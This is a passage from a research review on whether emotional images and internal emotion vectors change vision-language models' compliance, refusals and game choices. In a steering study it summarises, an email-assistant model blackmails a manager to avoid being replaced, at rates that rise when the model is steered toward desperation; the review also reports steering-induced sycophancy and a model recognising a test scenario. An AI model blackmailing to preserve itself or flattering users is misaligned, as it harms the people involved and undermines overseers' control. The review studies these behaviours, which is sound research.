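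*Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, lists one retest of the original study, by Maier and colleagues in 2024, and classifies it as failed. In that retest, whether people read about one victim or many explained essentially none of the variation in their donations. The upper end of the confidence interval was 0.3% of the variation, which corresponds to a d of about 0.11. Maier and colleagues asked about hypothetical money, so a defender of the original can still argue that people behave differently when they have five real dollars to give.

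A second well-known study, *The "identified victim" effect* (2005), came closer to testing the effect of a photograph, because its identified and unidentified victims differed mainly in whether they were pictured. A single identified child attracted considerably more money than a single unidentified one, but this was not true for a group of eight. A later replication, in which 1,835 Americans made hypothetical donations, found no effect of identification or the number of victims.

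Across all the experiments in an earlier meta-analysis, the average correlation between seeing an identified victim and giving was 0.05 (d = 0.10). Hart and colleagues acknowledge that even their large study could easily have missed an effect that small. When Maier and colleagues corrected the meta-analysis for publication bias, the correlation fell to 0.002.

### Disgust and moral judgment

In the experiments on disgust, the source of the feeling is unrelated to the decision. Schnall, Haidt and colleagues (2008), in *Disgust as Embodied Moral Judgment*, made people feel disgusted and then asked how wrong various acts were. The four experiments used a bad smell, a filthy room, a memory and a film clip to cause the disgust. Disgusted people judged the acts more harshly, though in three of the experiments this depended on how much attention they generally paid to their own bodies. The film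 experiment also included a sad clip, which did not have the same effect. Even if the result is sound, it does not imply that unpleasant pictures in general would make people stricter.

Schnall, Benton and Harvey (2008), in *With a Clean Conscience*, reported the reverse effect. People judged moral wrongs less harshly after unscrambling sentences about cleanliness. In a second experiment, everyone watched a disgusting film clip, and those who then washed their hands were more lenient than the rest. Each experiment had only about 40 participants. Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan (2014), in *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?*, repeated the two experiments with the original materials on 208 and 126 students, and found almost no difference between the groups.

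Schnall objected that many of the new participants had rated the acts as extremely wrong, which left little room for the effect to show. Johnson and colleagues replied with further analyses and found no sign that these high ratings had hidden an effect. Their result strictly concerns cleanliness, though it is sometimes cited as a failure of the disgust effect. All the students in the second experiment had seen the disgusting clip, and only the hand-washing differed.

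*Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) is the better guide to disgust itself. It combined 50 published and unpublished studies and found that disgust made moral judgments harsher by an average d of 0.11, which fell to −0.01 after correction for publication bias. Landy and Goodwin regard even 0.11 as an upper limit because many of the studies had confounds. The effect was strongest for tastes and smells, which suggests that pictures would have less influence. The studies also measured condemnation rather than helping, and someone who condemns a thief more harshly may be just as willing to help a stranger.

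### Does it matter whether the picture is relevant?

The girl's picture in the charity letter is part of the request because it shows who needs the money. Someone who gives more after seeing it is responding to relevant information, though perhaps not very sensibly, since children who aren't pictured can be just as hungry. A bad smell gives no information about whether it is wrong to keep a lost wallet. Pictures of eyes are an intermediate case. They don't change what anyone owes for coffee, but they suggest that someone may be checking, and a person who believes that has a reason to pay.

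The average published effects for identified victims and for incidental disgust are almost identical, at 0.10 and 0.11, and both drop to about zero after correction. Relevant pictures still have slightly better results if pictures of eyes, which were linked to a 35% reduction in antisocial behaviour, count as relevant to someone about to drop litter or steal a bicycle. No unrelated picture or feeling in these three literatures has a comparable result.

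Information also seems to matter more than emotion. In another experiment, Hart and colleagues told 924 Americans about women in poverty living in either the United States or Kenya. The number of women made no difference to any outcome, even though the pictures changed with it. Where the women lived, which is a fact about the case, made no difference to donations, but it affected people's willingness to volunteer (a d of about 0.27, based on the published test statistics) and, more strongly, their support for government help for such women (about 0.86).

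### The effect size that models would have to match

For an emotional picture that has no bearing on the decision, then, a d of 0.1 is a generous estimate of the effect on people, and the true figure may be zero. To apply this to compliance, it helps to turn it into an odds ratio. A common conversion multiplies d by π/√3 to get the natural logarithm of the odds ratio. A d of 0.1 gives an odds ratio of about 1.20, which would change compliance as follows:

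| Compliance with neutral pictures | Compliance with emotional pictures | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 11.8% | 1.8 points |
| 50% | 54.5% | 4.5 points |

Even in the last case, where the change is easiest to see, a tester would need about 1,900 independent answers per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The 35% reduction in antisocial behaviour suggests a higher upper limit on the effect. If 20% of people would normally drop litter and pictures of eyes reduce that to 13%, the odds fall by a factor of about 1.7, equivalent to a d of 0.28. This is about the largest effect that any of this research supports, and it depends on a picture that gives people a reason to behave well.

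The comparison has to use odds ratios or percentages, because the effect size d in these human studies depends on how much people differ from one another, not on how much answers vary from picture to picture.

An effect much larger than these would not be human-like either. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a blank white image, which has no emotional content, changed one model's odds of refusing harmless requests by a factor of about 4.3. The figure comparable to the human one is therefore the difference between the effects of sad and neutral pictures.

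## Do models register the emotion in a picture?

The emotion in a picture can change whether a model complies only if the model registers that emotion. If a vision-language model cannot tell a crying child from a laughing one, any difference in compliance between the two photographs must come from something else, such as colour or composition. Researchers have tested whether models register emotion by asking them what people would feel on seeing a picture, and by measuring a model's internal activity as it processes one.

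### Asking models to rate pictures

Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Affect Analysis*, tested 16 models on 1,676 pictures from the Florida and Warsaw sets and the AI-generated library. Every model had to name the emotion each picture would cause most strongly. Seven also rated how strongly an average person would feel each emotion. They rated each picture 50 times, roughly the number of people who had rated it.

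The models' ratings of valence closely matched people's, with an average correlation between 0.84 and 0.96 depending on the picture set. The average correlation was between 0.79 and 0.92 for sadness, but only 0.44 to 0.52 for arousal. People also disagree with each other about arousal, which limits how well any model can match them. But in the AI-generated library, two halves of the human raters agreed with each other (0.69) much better than the models agreed with people (0.44). The models also tended to overestimate how strongly people would react.

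Newer models generally did better, and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average correlation on all three sets. Researchers can therefore be fairly confident that a recent model would rate a standard sad picture as unpleasant. Matching sad and neutral pictures on arousal is harder, because a model may give very different ratings to two pictures that people find equally intense.

Content filters stopped Gemini 2.5 Flash from rating 88 pictures and GPT-4.1 from rating 34, but blocked none for the newer Gemini and GPT models. A compliance study that counted these blocks as refusals would wrongly attribute them to the model. The blocked pictures are also likely to be among the most intense, so losing them weakens the test.

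Bhattacharyya and Wang (2025), in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Emotion Recognition*, had reached a much more negative conclusion with seven older models. On a scale where 1 is perfect, GPT-4o scored 0.64 on one picture set and 0.20 on a set of abstract paintings. The results were poor partly because Bhattacharyya and Wang had filtered the two largest collections, keeping only pictures that a specially trained classifier had got wrong or been unsure about.

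They also found that the wording of a prompt can affect how well models do the task. The open models did worse when the list of possible answers began with the negative emotions than when it was alphabetical, although GPT-4o did not. Telling a model to take an optimistic or a pessimistic view also made it do worse. Asking a model once whether a picture is sad is therefore a weak manipulation check (a test of whether the picture had the property it was meant to have).

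Even perfect ratings would not show whether a model registers a picture's emotion unprompted, because the rating question directs the model to it. Someone asking how to open a locked door doesn't mention the emotion in the accompanying picture. To find out whether the model still registers it, researchers have to look at the model's internal activity.

### How to extract an emotion vector

A model processes each token in a series of stages called layers. At each layer, the model's activity for that token is a list of thousands of numbers, which one can think of as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. An emotion vector is a direction in that space that corresponds to an emotion concept. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, extracted 171 of them from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5:

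1. They chose 171 emotion words, such as "desperate", "calm" and "sad", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, 12 on each of 100 topics.
2. They ran the stories through the model and recorded its activity about two-thirds of the way through the layers. For each story they averaged over all tokens from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
3. They averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions.
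4. They removed the directions in which activity varied most across emotionally neutral texts, since that variation has little to do with emotion.

Suppose the activity were just two numbers, averaging (5, 1) for sad stories, (1, 3) for calm ones and (3, 5) for angry ones. The overall average is (3, 3), so step 3 gives a "sad" vector of (2, −2). A new text with activity of (4, 2) lies in the sad direction from the average, and one with (2, 4) lies in the opposite direction.

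The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user says they feel great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of the painkiller Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The two messages differ by a single digit, but in the later layers the "terrified" vector was more active for 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous overdose.

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for the main axes along which the vectors differ. The first axis accounts for 26% of the variation, and an emotion's position on it correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of that emotion's valence. The second accounts for 15% and correlates at 0.66 with arousal.

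This resemblance to human ratings is weaker evidence than it seems, and Sofroniew and colleagues did not find it surprising. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated part of the work with static word vectors, which give each word the same numbers in every context. Averaging these vectors was enough to identify the emotion in a story, even when the story did not contain the word for it. Most of this was possible with only the static vectors for the emotion words. Any system that records which words occur together will have a rough map of human emotions, so it matters more whether the map affects what the model does.

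### What steering changes

Researchers answer that question by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activity while it runs. If h is the activity at some token, r its typical size and v an emotion vector of length 1, steering replaces h with h + s·r·v. Researchers choose the strength s, and at s = 0.05 the added vector is a twentieth the size of typical activity.

In one of Sofroniew and colleagues' scenarios, the model is a company's email assistant. It learns that a new AI system will soon replace it, and that the manager in charge of the change is having an affair. They used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognised the scenario as a test too often. Steering had a large effect on how often the model blackmailed the manager:

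| Steering at strength 0.05 | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

Compliance has more in common with sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Steering the model toward "loving" increased sycophancy. When a user wrote that their paintings predicted disasters, the steered model called the paintings a gift, while the unsteered model politely explained why coincidences can look like predictions.

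An emotion vector can also change which tasks a model prefers. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people, and scored the activities on the Elo scale used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed the words describing an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, enough for the model to choose it about 77% of the time over an activity that previously had the same score. Adding the "hostile" vector lowered the score by 303 points.

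Valence alone does not predict the direction of such effects. Both "happy" and "sad" reduced blackmail, for example, so knowing that a picture is unpleasant would not be enough to predict which way behaviour would move. Similarly, in the human disgust experiments, a disgusting film clip made people's moral judgments harsher but a sad one did not.

*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reviews the steering result most relevant to refusal, which comes from a study by Han and colleagues. They trained a small language model on a maze game and found a direction in its activity that separated good outcomes from bad ones. Pushing the model towards the "bad" end made it refuse more requests, and pushing it towards the "good" end made it comply with more. But this direction is only slightly aligned with the valence axis of the emotion vectors (a cosine similarity of 0.12, where 1 means the same direction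 and 0 means a right angle).

None of these results implies that a model has lasting moods. The emotion vectors track the emotion relevant to the current text, and Sofroniew and colleagues found no convincing sign of a persistent emotional state. A model can still draw on earlier tokens, so earlier emotion can affect later text. In one test, a user said that married life had been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then used the same words in both cases to ask for advice about an anniversary party. The "happy" vector was more active after "good", both during the shared words and just before the reply. But a troubled marriage is relevant to planning an anniversary party, so the test shows that emotional context can reach the answer but doesn't show whether irrelevant emotion can too.

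The emotion in a model's reply may also differ from the emotion in the input. Just before the reply, the "loving" vector became more active whether the user was frightened, excited or rude. If models treat pictures the same way, a photograph of a crying child might be more likely to produce a warm reply than a sad reply.

### From stories to pictures

All of those tests used text. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise from three open vision-language models. They derived some sets from stories and others from photographs of faces, AI-generated portraits and AI-generated scenes. For pictures, they averaged the activity over the image tokens.

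For the same emotion in the same model, the picture-derived and story-derived vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.15 to 0.31, or an angle of about 72 to 81 degrees. They pointed in quite different directions, but were still more similar than chance, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost exactly at right angles.

The two kinds of vector nevertheless had similar effects. Xing and colleagues added them to the image tokens while a model processed photographs of faces, and measured how likely it was to name each emotion. The table shows how many times more likely a model typically was to name an emotion when that emotion's vector was added, calculated from the published changes in log-probability for one set of faces.

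| Model | Vector from pictures | Vector from stories | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 143 | 118 | 1.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.9 | 6.6 | 1.1 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 3.6 | 3.3 | 1.0 |

Vectors that point in such different directions can have similar effects if they share a small part that produces most of the effect. Xing and colleagues found evidence of this. They combined all the models and sources to find what the emotion vectors had in common, then split each Qwen3-VL vector into a shared part and a remainder. The shared part steered the model slightly better than the whole vector did, and the remainder had almost no effect.

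The vectors also help the model recognize emotions. When Xing and colleagues removed them from Qwen3-VL's activity, its accuracy at naming emotions in the same set of faces fell from 98.6% to 78.1%, while removing random directions made no real difference. The model evidently has other information to draw on, since 78.1% is still far above chance.

Xing and colleagues then asked Qwen3-VL whether the faces suggested "safe" or "dangerous". Adding anger multiplied the odds of a "dangerous" answer by about 4 on one set of faces and 13 on another, and adding fear multiplied them by about 3 and 7. Adding happiness roughly halved the odds.

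This suggests how an emotional picture might lead to a refusal. A frightened or angry face could make the picture seem dangerous, and the accompanying request might then seem dangerous too. But Xing and colleagues tested only the first step, in one model, using photographs of faces with no accompanying request. They also steered at a strength of 0.5, ten times the strength in the blackmail table. For the crying child, even the direction of the effect is unclear, because adding sadness favoured "safe" on one set of faces and "dangerous" on the other.

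### Tracing emotion from the picture to the reply

Steering adds the emotion artificially, so it cannot show how emotion gets from a picture into a reply. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models*, studied how this happens in Qwen3-VL-4B. They collected pictures with clear emotional expressions and used an AI image editor to make a neutral copy of each, keeping the rest as similar as possible. They then gave the model each version with the same paragraph about a neutral event. If the editing changed only the emotion, any difference in the emotional tone of the replies must come from the emotion in the picture.

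To find the route, they used activation patching. They ran the model on the neutral copy, replaced part of its activity with activity recorded from the emotional original, and checked whether the emotion returned to the reply. The part that mattered most changed from layer to layer:

| Layers | Most effective tokens to replace | Increase in replies with the right emotion |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | Image tokens | 15.0% |
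| 8–18 | Words of the question | 16.2% |
| 19–35 | Last token before the reply | 17.3% |

The emotion therefore seems to move from the image tokens into the words of the question, and then to the point where the reply begins. If the same happened with the door question, the child's distress would affect how the model processed the request itself, as carry-over requires.

However, Zhang, Sun and colleagues were studying how the model describes emotion, so the picture's emotion was relevant to the task. The model might not pass that emotion on when the user asks about a lock. They also put the picture before the text, and a picture's emotion could pass through the question only if the picture came first. In the blank-image study, even pictures placed after the request changed refusal rates.

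### What kind of state is it?

Even if a photograph of a crying child activates a model's "sad" vector, the model may not be in a state like sadness. Williams argues that the existing evidence does not distinguish a valenced state, one that is pleasant or unpleasant to be in, from several alternatives. The model might prefer outcomes in which children are safe, or judge the child's distress to be bad. It might simply represent the child as sad, as a person can notice a stranger's sadness without sharing it. Or it might be playing a kind assistant and writing what such a character would say.

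Williams accepts that models have internal states that can be positive or negative, vary in degree, and arise without anyone asking about them. But preferences and beliefs could meet those conditions too. A valenced state should also make the model seek what is pleasant and avoid what is unpleasant, and it should belong to the model rather than to someone the model is describing. In people and animals, such states also bias attention, memory and judgment. Someone in a bad mood tends to interpret ambiguous things more negatively.

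That last effect matters most for borderline requests, which are ambiguous by design. Affective priming predicts that a model in an unpleasant state would treat the door question as more suspicious. According to Williams, none of the three main studies under review, including the one by Sofroniew and colleagues, tested for this bias.

Some evidence suggests that the model is representing someone else's emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same vectors represent the emotions of the user, the assistant and fictional characters. When Xing and colleagues steered Qwen3-VL and asked who felt the added emotion, the effect was strongest for the person in the photograph. It was no stronger for the assistant than for a third person who was not in the picture.

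The results for anger fit this idea too. Williams notes that fear makes people's judgments more pessimistic, while anger makes them more optimistic. In Qwen3-VL, both emotions shifted the model's answers toward "dangerous". For anger, this makes sense if the vector represents an angry face, since an angry person can be a threat, but not if it makes the model react as an angry person would. The comparison is loose because the human experiments did not ask people to judge faces.

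A related objection is that the vectors may represent situations rather than emotions. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) points out that people describe situations in emotional language, so a vector extracted from stories about desperate characters could partly represent "cornered, with no time left". Steering with it would then make the model act as though it were cornered. Similarly, a "sad" vector activated by the photograph might represent "a child is in trouble", information about the world that could be a proper reason to answer differently.

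*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise treats the findings as evidence about emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues largely agree, but they argue that the distinction may not matter for understanding what a model does. They are right that compliance could change under any of these descriptions, but the descriptions lead to different predictions. If the model is only representing the child's sadness, the effect should shrink when the text explains that the photograph is an unrelated news picture. A state more like a mood should be harder to remove with an explanation, and only that would closely resemble the human effect.

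### From steering to an ordinary picture

Steering shows how a state can affect a model when researchers impose it, but an ordinary picture may produce that state only weakly or not at all. Steering raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, an odds ratio of about 9, while a generous estimate for the effect of incidental pictures on people is 1.2. These figures cannot be compared until someone measures how far a photograph moves a model along the vector used for steering.

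Suppose that steering at a strength of 0.05 raises compliance with borderline requests from 40% to 60%, and that a sad photograph shifts the model's activity a tenth as far. If the effect is proportional, the photograph would raise compliance by 2 percentage points. But effects are not always proportional. Steering towards "angry" increased blackmail up to a strength of about 0.025, and stronger steering then reduced it, apparently because extreme anger disrupted the model's planning.

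Unsteered runs are a better guide to normal behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues compared six versions of the blackmail scenario and found that the "desperate" vector tended to be more active in versions that led to more blackmail. With only six versions, though, some other difference in wording could have caused both the higher activity and the blackmail.

Adding a direction can also change a model's behaviour even if that direction normally has little effect. Williams cites a study by Gilg and colleagues in which adding a "preference" direction changed which tasks a model chose, but removing it left the model's ordinary choices essentially unchanged.

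Removal tests are therefore more informative about ordinary pictures than steering is. To test compliance this way, researchers would send the same request with an emotional picture and with its neutral copy, measure how much more the emotional picture moves the emotion vector, and cancel the extra movement. If compliance returned to the level of the neutral copy, the emotion vector would explain the difference. The blank-image study did something similar when it blocked later use of the image tokens, which removed most of the extra refusals. Neither Xing and colleagues nor Zhang, Sun and colleagues tried this with emotion and refusals, so the evidence that emotional pictures change a model's decisions has to come from behavioural experiments.

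## Experiments on pictures and models' choices

Ong, of the Singapore company ST Engineering, ran the experiment on AI models that most resembles a human priming study. Ong showed six vision-language models pictures of kind or aggressive people, then had them choose between cooperating and acting selfishly in a game. Both choices comply with the request, so the experiment measures selfishness, not compliance. It is still useful because the pictures had no stated connection to the game.

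### The game

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect (take the selfish option) without knowing what the other will do. Ong called the options C and D, told the model that it was player A in a competition, and described the payoffs as losses:

| | Player B chooses C | Player B chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| Player A chooses C | A loses $1 | A loses $5 |
| Player A chooses D | A loses nothing | A loses $3 |

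D is cheaper for A whatever B does. But if both players reason this way, they each lose $3, when they could each have lost $1 by choosing C. Cooperation makes more sense when the players meet repeatedly, because each can punish the other later.

The instructions describe a repeated game and mention a summary of all earlier rounds, but in every published prompt that summary is "No prior rounds." The model gets no information about its opponent's moves, so the paper's 200 rounds are 200 samples of the same opening move. They can show whether a picture changes that move, but not how a model responds right after a partner cheats.

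Ong made 30 pictures of each kind with three image generators, using requests such as "generate an image of a person being kind and helpful". One generator kept producing near copies, sometimes changing only one object, such as replacing money with burgers. The 30 pictures therefore provide less evidence than 30 independent ones would. The experiment included no neutral pictures, and the paper reports no manipulation check.

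Each model answered 200 times for each picture. Without a picture, some models made the same choice almost every time, so Ong raised their temperature setting, which makes the choice of tokens more random. The temperature was 0.7 for the three open models, 1.0 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and 1.3 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

### How much the choices changed

The paper gives the average number of selfish choices out of 200. As percentages, the defection rates are:

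| Model | Kind pictures | Aggressive pictures | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.3% | 1.6% | 1.3 points | 5.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.6% | 7.0% | 5.4 points | 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91.7% | 96.7% | 5.0 points | 2.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 29.8% | 38.4% | 8.6 points | 1.5 |
| Pixtral 12B | 63.2% | 73.3% | 10.1 points | 1.6 |
| LLaMA 3.2 | 79.4% | 79.5% | 0.1 points | 1.0 |

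Five of the six models defected more often with aggressive pictures than with kind ones, though the evidence for Gemini is weaker (p = 0.02). The sixth, LLaMA 3.2, showed no difference. GPT-4o had the largest odds ratio, but it gave only 19 selfish answers in 6,000 with kind pictures and 93 in about 5,800 with aggressive ones. Ong thinks changes of 5 to 10 points may be too small to matter in some applications.

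In people, a generous estimate for the effect of an unrelated emotional picture was an odds ratio of 1.2, and the largest effect with any support was about 1.7. The odds ratios for Qwen and Pixtral fall between those figures, and those for three other models exceed both. However, this comparison makes the models' effects look larger because their odds ratios compare aggressive pictures with kind ones, which should differ more in effect than an emotional picture and a neutral one.

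Temperature also makes the models hard to compare. If the choice depends on a single token, the logarithm of the odds ratio is inversely proportional to the temperature. At a temperature of 1, Qwen's odds ratio would be roughly 1.3 instead of 1.5, and GPT-4o's would be roughly 8 instead of 5.2.

These averages seem to leave out one aggressive picture. GPT-4o's average of 3.21 selfish choices matches 93 choices over 29 pictures, and no whole number divided by 30 rounds to 3.21. A separate table of paired differences appears to include all 30 pictures. Its gaps are slightly smaller, at 8.3 points for Qwen and 9.5 for Pixtral, but the overall result is the same.

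### Recomputing Cohen's d

A larger error affects the published values of Cohen's d. GPT-4o's means were 0.63 and 3.21 selfish choices out of 200, with standard deviations of 1.10 and 3.75, so the standard formula gives:

√((1.10² + 3.75²)/2) = √7.64 = 2.76

d = (3.21 − 0.63)/2.76 = 0.93

For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the means were 3.23 and 13.93, with standard deviations of 3.58 and 12.60:

√((3.58² + 12.60²)/2) = √85.8 = 9.26

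d = (13.93 − 3.23)/9.26 = 1.16

The same calculation gives a lower figure than the published one for every model that showed an effect:

| Model | Published d | Recomputed d |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.31 | 0.93 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 1.97 | 1.37 |
| Pixtral 12B | 1.24 | 0.87 |
| LLaMA 3.2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The published figures for the first five models are 1.40 to 1.44 times too high, close to √2 (about 1.41). Dividing by 2 after taking the square root, instead of before, would inflate d by exactly √2. This error probably explains the inflated figures, although it does not reproduce every one to the last digit.

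Four of the recomputed values still count as large by psychologists' usual standard, but only relative to the variation between pictures.

### The effect of any picture

Ong also took 200 answers from each model without a picture. Pixtral defected in 37% of these, compared with 63% with kind pictures and 73% with aggressive ones. Adding a picture of a kind person raised selfish choices by 26 points, and replacing it with an aggressive person added only 10 more. Chance variation in the 200 answers could account for about 7 points either way, far less than 26. If the idea of kindness had been the main influence on Pixtral, the kind pictures should have made it less selfish.

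The other three models did not follow Pixtral's pattern, and aggressive pictures did not make any of them more selfish than they were without a picture. Qwen defected 40% of the time without a picture, about as often with aggressive pictures (38%), and less often with kind ones (30%). LLaMA's rate fell from 86% without a picture to 79% with either type. Gemini always defected without a picture and slightly less often with one.

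Ong suggests that distraction may have caused these shifts but leaves them outside the paper's scope. The shifts resemble the changes in refusal that Zhang and colleagues produced with a blank white image. Testing a set of neutral pictures would have shown how much of each shift came from including any picture and how much came from the person in it.

Putting a question into a picture can have an even larger effect. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models moral dilemmas about sacrificing some lives to save others. Each model received the dilemmas as text, as pictures that included the text, or as its own captions of the pictures. With text, Llama 3.2 90B chose to act about 10% of the time when acting would save one person and kill ten, and about 60% of the time when acting would save ten and kill one. With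 the picture, it acted 30% to 35% of the time regardless of how many people would be saved or killed. LLaVA-v1.6-34B acted about 10% of the time with text and almost always with the picture.

Captions mostly gave results similar to those from plain text, so the extra detail in the scene probably did not cause the effect. Poor reading probably wasn't the cause either, because the models could transcribe the text in the pictures almost perfectly. Yang and colleagues compare the effect to fast, intuitive thinking in people, but their results would look the same if models make less use of numbers they receive as image tokens.

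### Red and green payoffs

For a second experiment, Ong put the payoff table into a picture and coloured two of its cells. One version had mutual cooperation in green and mutual defection in red, and the other swapped the colours. Each model gave 1,000 answers to each version, with these defection rates:

| Model | Cooperation green, defection red | Cooperation red, defection green |
|---|---|---|
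| GPT-4o | 1.3% | 8.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 38.0% | 96.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 40.8% | 46.3% |
| Pixtral 12B | 3.0% | 12.3% |
| LLaMA 3.2 | 58.2% | 60.0% |

Gemini's change of 58 points is by far the largest in the paper, with an odds ratio of about 44. The differences for Claude and LLaMA could easily be due to chance. Claude had responded clearly to the pictures of people and Gemini only weakly, so a model's sensitivity to one kind of visual cue does not predict its sensitivity to another.

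The experiment used only one pair of images, with a thousand answers to each. This is enough to measure the response to those two images precisely, but it doesn't show that other red and green tables would have the same effect.

Colour is also a poor example of an irrelevant cue. People often mark good options in a table green and bad ones red, so a model could reasonably take the green cell as a recommendation. In *biasing llm response with visual stimuli*, researchers marked one of the possible answers in a picture before showing it to models, and the models' answers shifted clearly towards the marked one. They interpret this as a bias towards whatever the user seems to intend or emphasise.

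Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, varied colour much more thoroughly. They took 100 short sentences, each containing both positive and negative words, and turned them into images. Each sentence appeared once in black and 36 times with either its positive or its negative words in colour, in six colours at three strengths. The models labelled each sentence positive (+1), neutral (0) or negative (−1).

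Qwen2-VL-7B's average label rose by up to 0.42 when the positive words were green or blue, equivalent to 42 in 100 sentences moving up one step. It fell by up to 0.48 when the negative words were red. Blue doesn't usually mean "good", so colour may work partly by drawing attention to a word. Colour hardly changed the labels given by two LLaVA models. When longer sentences had praise in one half and criticism in the other, Qwen2-VL always labelled them according to the second half, and colour made no difference. Because the effects depend so much on the model and the layout, they are hard to judge from one pair of images.

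Ong took the written explanation of the payoffs out of the prompt, then tried to remove the colour effect from Pixtral by hiding some of its image tokens. The effect remained statistically significant until Ong hid 90% of the tokens, by which point Pixtral could no longer read the payoffs either.

### Ignoring the picture or thinking first

Ong also tested two ways of reducing the effect of the kind and aggressive pictures. One was to begin the question with "Ignoring the image". The other was to tell the model to think step by step, "using Theory of Mind and planning ahead" (theory of mind means working out what someone else is thinking). Ong tried the second only on the three open models. The table shows how many percentage points higher the defection rate was with aggressive pictures than with kind ones.

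| Model | Ordinary question | "Ignoring the image" | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.3 | 0.3 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5.4 | 3.2 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.0 | 1.2 | not tested |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 8.6 | 7.4 | 2.2 |
| Pixtral 12B | 10.1 | 8.2 | 0.7 |
| LLaMA 3.2 | 0.1 | −1.1 | −3.3 |

The instruction to ignore the image reduced the gap in all five models that had one, but only GPT-4o's reduction was statistically significant. Pixtral still defected 63% of the time with kind pictures, the same as before and far above its 37% without a picture, so the instruction did not remove the effect of simply having a picture.

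Step-by-step reasoning nearly eliminated the gap in Qwen and Pixtral. It also made both models defect more often overall, at rates of 57% to 60% for Qwen and about 81% for Pixtral. Both results would be expected if the models' reasoning led to the conclusion that defecting is better whatever the opponent does, because the picture would then have little left to influence. Ong argues that reasoning instead amplified the picture's influence on LLaMA. But LLaMA's gap of −3.3 points was not significant, and it was opposite to the direction priming predicts.

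Reasoning does not always protect a model from emotional influence. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, steered small models towards six emotions while they played games that included the prisoner's dilemma. In 18 of 23 models, steering changed choices more when the model reasoned step by step. This is compatible with the result of the picture experiment, because Lin and colleagues added the emotion vector at every token, so a longer chain of reasoning was steered more times. In the picture experiment, the only outside influence was the picture at the start.

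Their study also tested random vectors, a control that the picture experiment lacks. When Qwen3-VL-4B answered without step-by-step reasoning, emotion vectors moved its choices by 12.0% of the available range on average, and random vectors moved them by 12.6%. Counting only movement in the direction that human research would predict, the figures were 1.1% for emotion vectors and −0.1% for random vectors. Nearly all of the change came from disturbing the model rather than from anything specific to emotion.

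### Is this priming?

Ong calls the effect of the kind and aggressive pictures priming, which would be the right word if they changed the opening move without giving the model a reason to change it. But a model could easily think the picture shows its opponent, because the instructions mention another player and communication between the two, and the model is then shown a picture of a person without explanation.

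If so, defecting more often against an aggressive person would be sensible. If the model thinks the opponent will choose D with probability p, it expects to lose 1 + 4p dollars by choosing C and 3p dollars by choosing D, so D saves 1 + p dollars on average. The saving is $1.20 against someone who defects 20% of the time and $1.80 against someone who defects 80% of the time. The opponent's likelihood of defecting matters more in a repeated game, since cooperating first is worthwhile only if the other player is likely to cooperate in return. The picture could also be a hint about how the user wants the model to play.

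The best argument for carry-over is that most of the gap remained in Claude, Qwen and Pixtral when the question included an instruction to ignore the image. A model that was deliberately using the picture as a clue about its opponent should have stopped. However, Pixtral also kept responding to the mere presence of a picture under this instruction, so it apparently could not ignore the image at all. Its continued response to what the picture showed is therefore weak evidence of whether it had been using the picture as a clue.

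The step-by-step results count somewhat against the hint explanation, but they don't settle the matter either. Thinking about the other player's mind should make a clue about that player more influential, but the gap shrank. However, a clue about the opponent hardly matters once a model has worked out that D is the better choice against any opponent.

A direct test would be to ask the model to predict the other player's move. If aggressive pictures make it predict defection more often, and that change accounts for its own extra defection, the pictures are working as hints about the opponent. Another test would describe the same picture as a portrait of the opponent in some prompts and as an unrelated stock photograph in others.

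Even if the effect is carry-over, it may have nothing to do with emotion. The pictures differ in how selfishly people are acting, which is also how D differs from C. The card game was similar, because the word "gamble", which made people bet more often, named one of the available choices. A photograph of a crying child shows neither a selfish nor an unselfish choice, so these results give little reason to expect that it would make a model more or less selfish.

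### Rated pictures and a newer model

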